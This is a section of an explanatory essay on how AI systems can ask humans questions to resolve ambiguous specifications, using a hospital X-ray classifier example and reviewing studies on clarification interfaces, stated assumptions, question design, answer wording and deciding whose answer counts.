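
### Putting the difference into words

A label on one untreated collapsed lung leaves open the reading "collapsed lung or drain". The instruction "flag collapsed lungs and ignore drains" also rules out that reading, provided the system can apply it correctly.

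Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, tested whether ordinary people can write such sentences. (Two of them also developed DivDis.) The interface shows pictures from one class, with those the model got right on one side and those it got wrong on the other. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." A second model, which measures how well a text matches a picture, then splits the training pictures into those that fit the phrase and those that don't. Retraining minimizes

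max(average loss on pictures that fit, average loss on pictures that don't),

so the model can't do well by sacrificing one group.

Twenty-six non-experts spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.4% with ordinary training to an average of 69.8% across participants, and to 82.5% for the most successful person. However, accuracy over all birds fell from 96.0% to 84.1%. The researchers used each person's best phrase, chosen by its results, so a typical phrase probably did worse. Many people wrote "forest" or "water", which identify the problem, but others wrote "eyes", "wings" or "birds".

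This method relies on showing people a model's mistakes, but a model that follows D makes none on the hospital's labelled images. The hospital could instead sort unlabelled images by whether L and D agree on them, and ask a radiologist how the two groups differ.

Language models can now write the question. According to *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), open-ended questions from a model bring out nuances of preference that people leave out of their own prompts. The coding assistant in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) asks yes-or-no questions about a program's behaviour and gives reasons for both answers. In the paper's example, a programmer is building a website for reviewing conference papers, and the assistant asks whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. The programmer answers yes and adds a comment that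 reviewers shouldn't see authors' names either. The comment box matters here because neither "yes" nor "no" expresses the rule the programmer wants.

The assistant keeps each answer in an editable list and writes tests to check that the program follows it. In a study of 14 programmers, participants' understanding of their program matched the code more closely with this assistant than with an ordinary planning assistant, which presents its decisions in a long document.

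A picture of what each reading uses could help a radiologist who doesn't know how to describe the difference. In Mayer and colleagues' text-processing software, pointing at part of a program highlighted the words it matched. One participant "absolutely loved" this, but fewer than half of the participants opened the pane that contained it. Highlighting may not be clear enough for X-rays, because a drain can lie right beside the edge of a collapsed lung. The highlighted areas for L and D could then overlap, and a radiologist might think the picture for D shows that the software had found the lung.

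### Stating an assumption

A system can also state which reading it is using and carry on. This takes little of the user's time, but the system first has to detect that more than one reading is possible.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues removed details from research questions, such as the place or period, a technical term, or what the user wanted from the answer. They gave the questions to three AI agents that search the literature and write long reports, and classified each response by whether the agent asked for the missing detail, stated an assumption, or showed no sign of noticing. No sign of noticing was the most common result in 34 of the 36 combinations of agent, missing detail and question set. When an agent did notice, it usually stated an assumption instead of asking. The main exception was GPT-5.4 with search tools, which on one question set,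 when all the key details were missing, asked in 18% of cases and stated an assumption in 8%.

Removing all these details reduced the quality scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and question set. For the two agents that cited their sources, the citations supported the claims about as well as before, so readers couldn't tell from the citations that a report had answered a different question. For example, one question was about using an inhaled drug to stop bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, the report was mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

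In three of the four types of incomplete question, quality scores fell further when the agent stated an assumption than when it didn't notice that anything was missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the larger gaps, which are harder to fill by guessing, so this result doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. The scores also leave out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it. An agent should state its assumptions before it begins the research, because a user who finds a wrong one at the end of a long report has to start again.

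The hospital could use stated assumptions for small matters, such as whether a report says "collapsed lung" or "pneumothorax". Assumptions about untreated lungs are riskier, because the mistakes may go unnoticed.

### Easy questions and wrong answers

A question can split the possible generalizations evenly and still be impossible for a person to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that needs to learn how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. One standard method splits the range in half by asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which hardly anyone could tell apart. The paper proves that the method's ideal question would offer two identical options.

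They replace it with information gain, which can also be written as

*H*(answer) − average *H*(answer, given what the person wants).

The first term measures how unsure the robot is of the answer, and the second measures how unsure the person would be. Suppose the robot thinks both answers are equally likely. If the options are so close that people choose the one they prefer only 55% of the time, the answer carries 0.007 bits of information. If they choose it 95% of the time, the answer carries 0.71 bits, about a hundred times as much.

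In studies with 15 people using simulations and 12 using a real robot, participants found these questions significantly easier than those from the older method. This result depends on a good model of when people get confused. A question can also be easy without being useful, such as whether a random pattern of pixels contains a tank.

People sometimes answer even easy questions wrongly. Fakhoury and colleagues' system discards every program that conflicts with an answer, so one wrong answer permanently removes the correct program. A safer system would instead lower the probability of each reading that conflicts with the answer. Suppose L has a probability of 0.1 and D has 0.9, and the radiologist gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. If the radiologist says to flag an untreated lung, L rises to 68%, and a second answer like it raises L to 98%. The second figure assumes that mistakes on the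 two questions are independent, so the second question should use a different image, preferably on another day.

People also need a way to decline to choose. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a test, and an "About Equal" option reduced wrong answers in Bıyık and colleagues' simulations.

Tired people probably make more mistakes, though these studies didn't measure that directly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with coding agents. Half of them said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five kinds of supervision were very or extremely demanding. In early trials of Aporia, too many questions at once overwhelmed people, while too few left them waiting, so Kasibatla and colleagues settled on five at a time. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a coding agent that asks only about choices that change what a program does, and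 uses earlier answers to decide which questions it still needs to ask. The paper leaves the effect on developers' effort to future work.

### Wording, and what happens after the answer

The wording of a question can decide the answer in advance. If the hospital's system asks "Is this lung collapsed?", an honest radiologist says yes whether the hospital wanted a lung detector or a drain detector, so the answer doesn't show which one it wanted. Asking "Should the software flag this image?" avoids this problem.

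A proposed answer can also steer people. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that their participants, who all accepted the correct answer 0, might not have caught the mistake if the assistant had proposed 3. People did reject the assistant's wrong proposals in another task, so they weren't agreeing with everything. A system could still reduce the risk by presenting L and D side by side in random order, with a reason for each and room to write a third answer.

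Asking people questions also changes how carefully they check what the model says next. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one was for a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within one week.

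| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, because the questions let the assistant match people's preferences. But people also accepted wrong recommendations more often, even though they could have found the mistakes by rereading their own list of requirements. Those who answered questions accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere. Preferences may explain part of this gap too, since the assistant had to guess them where it hadn't asked. However, people were also less likely to point out the mistake when it was in a part they had answered a question about.

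A radiologist who has just told the system how to treat drains may check images with drains less carefully, even though the system might have misapplied the answer. After getting the answer, the system could show two or three new X-rays and what it would now do with each.

### Whose answer counts?

The system should send a question to whoever has the authority to settle it, who may not be the person at the screen. A radiologist can say whether a lung is collapsed, but the hospital decides whether the software should look for collapsed lungs or chest drains. In Kasibatla and colleagues' example, the programmer is also running the conference and can decide who sees whose name, but a hired programmer would need to pass the question on.

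Sometimes several people have the authority to decide, and they disagree. If two radiologists label an image differently, one may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. The system can show each of them a few similar images. If both stick to their answers, they probably follow different rules, and averaging their labels would produce a rule that neither wants.

Bıyık and colleagues note that the right behaviour for a household robot is often personal, so it can differ between households. Suppose 60% of users want reading A and 40% want reading B. If the system gives everyone A, it fails 40% of them. Asking everyone is better if getting the wrong reading is more than 2.5 times as bad for a user as being asked.

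The hospital can't do this with untreated lungs, because one radiologist's preference for fewer alarms would put other people's patients at risk. It has to choose one rule and let individual users adjust only what affects themselves, such as the layout of a report. A developer could similarly decide which readings are acceptable and have the system ask each user to choose among them. If a user's answer falls outside those readings, the system should say so and refer the disagreement to the developer, instead of quietly following either the user or the developer.
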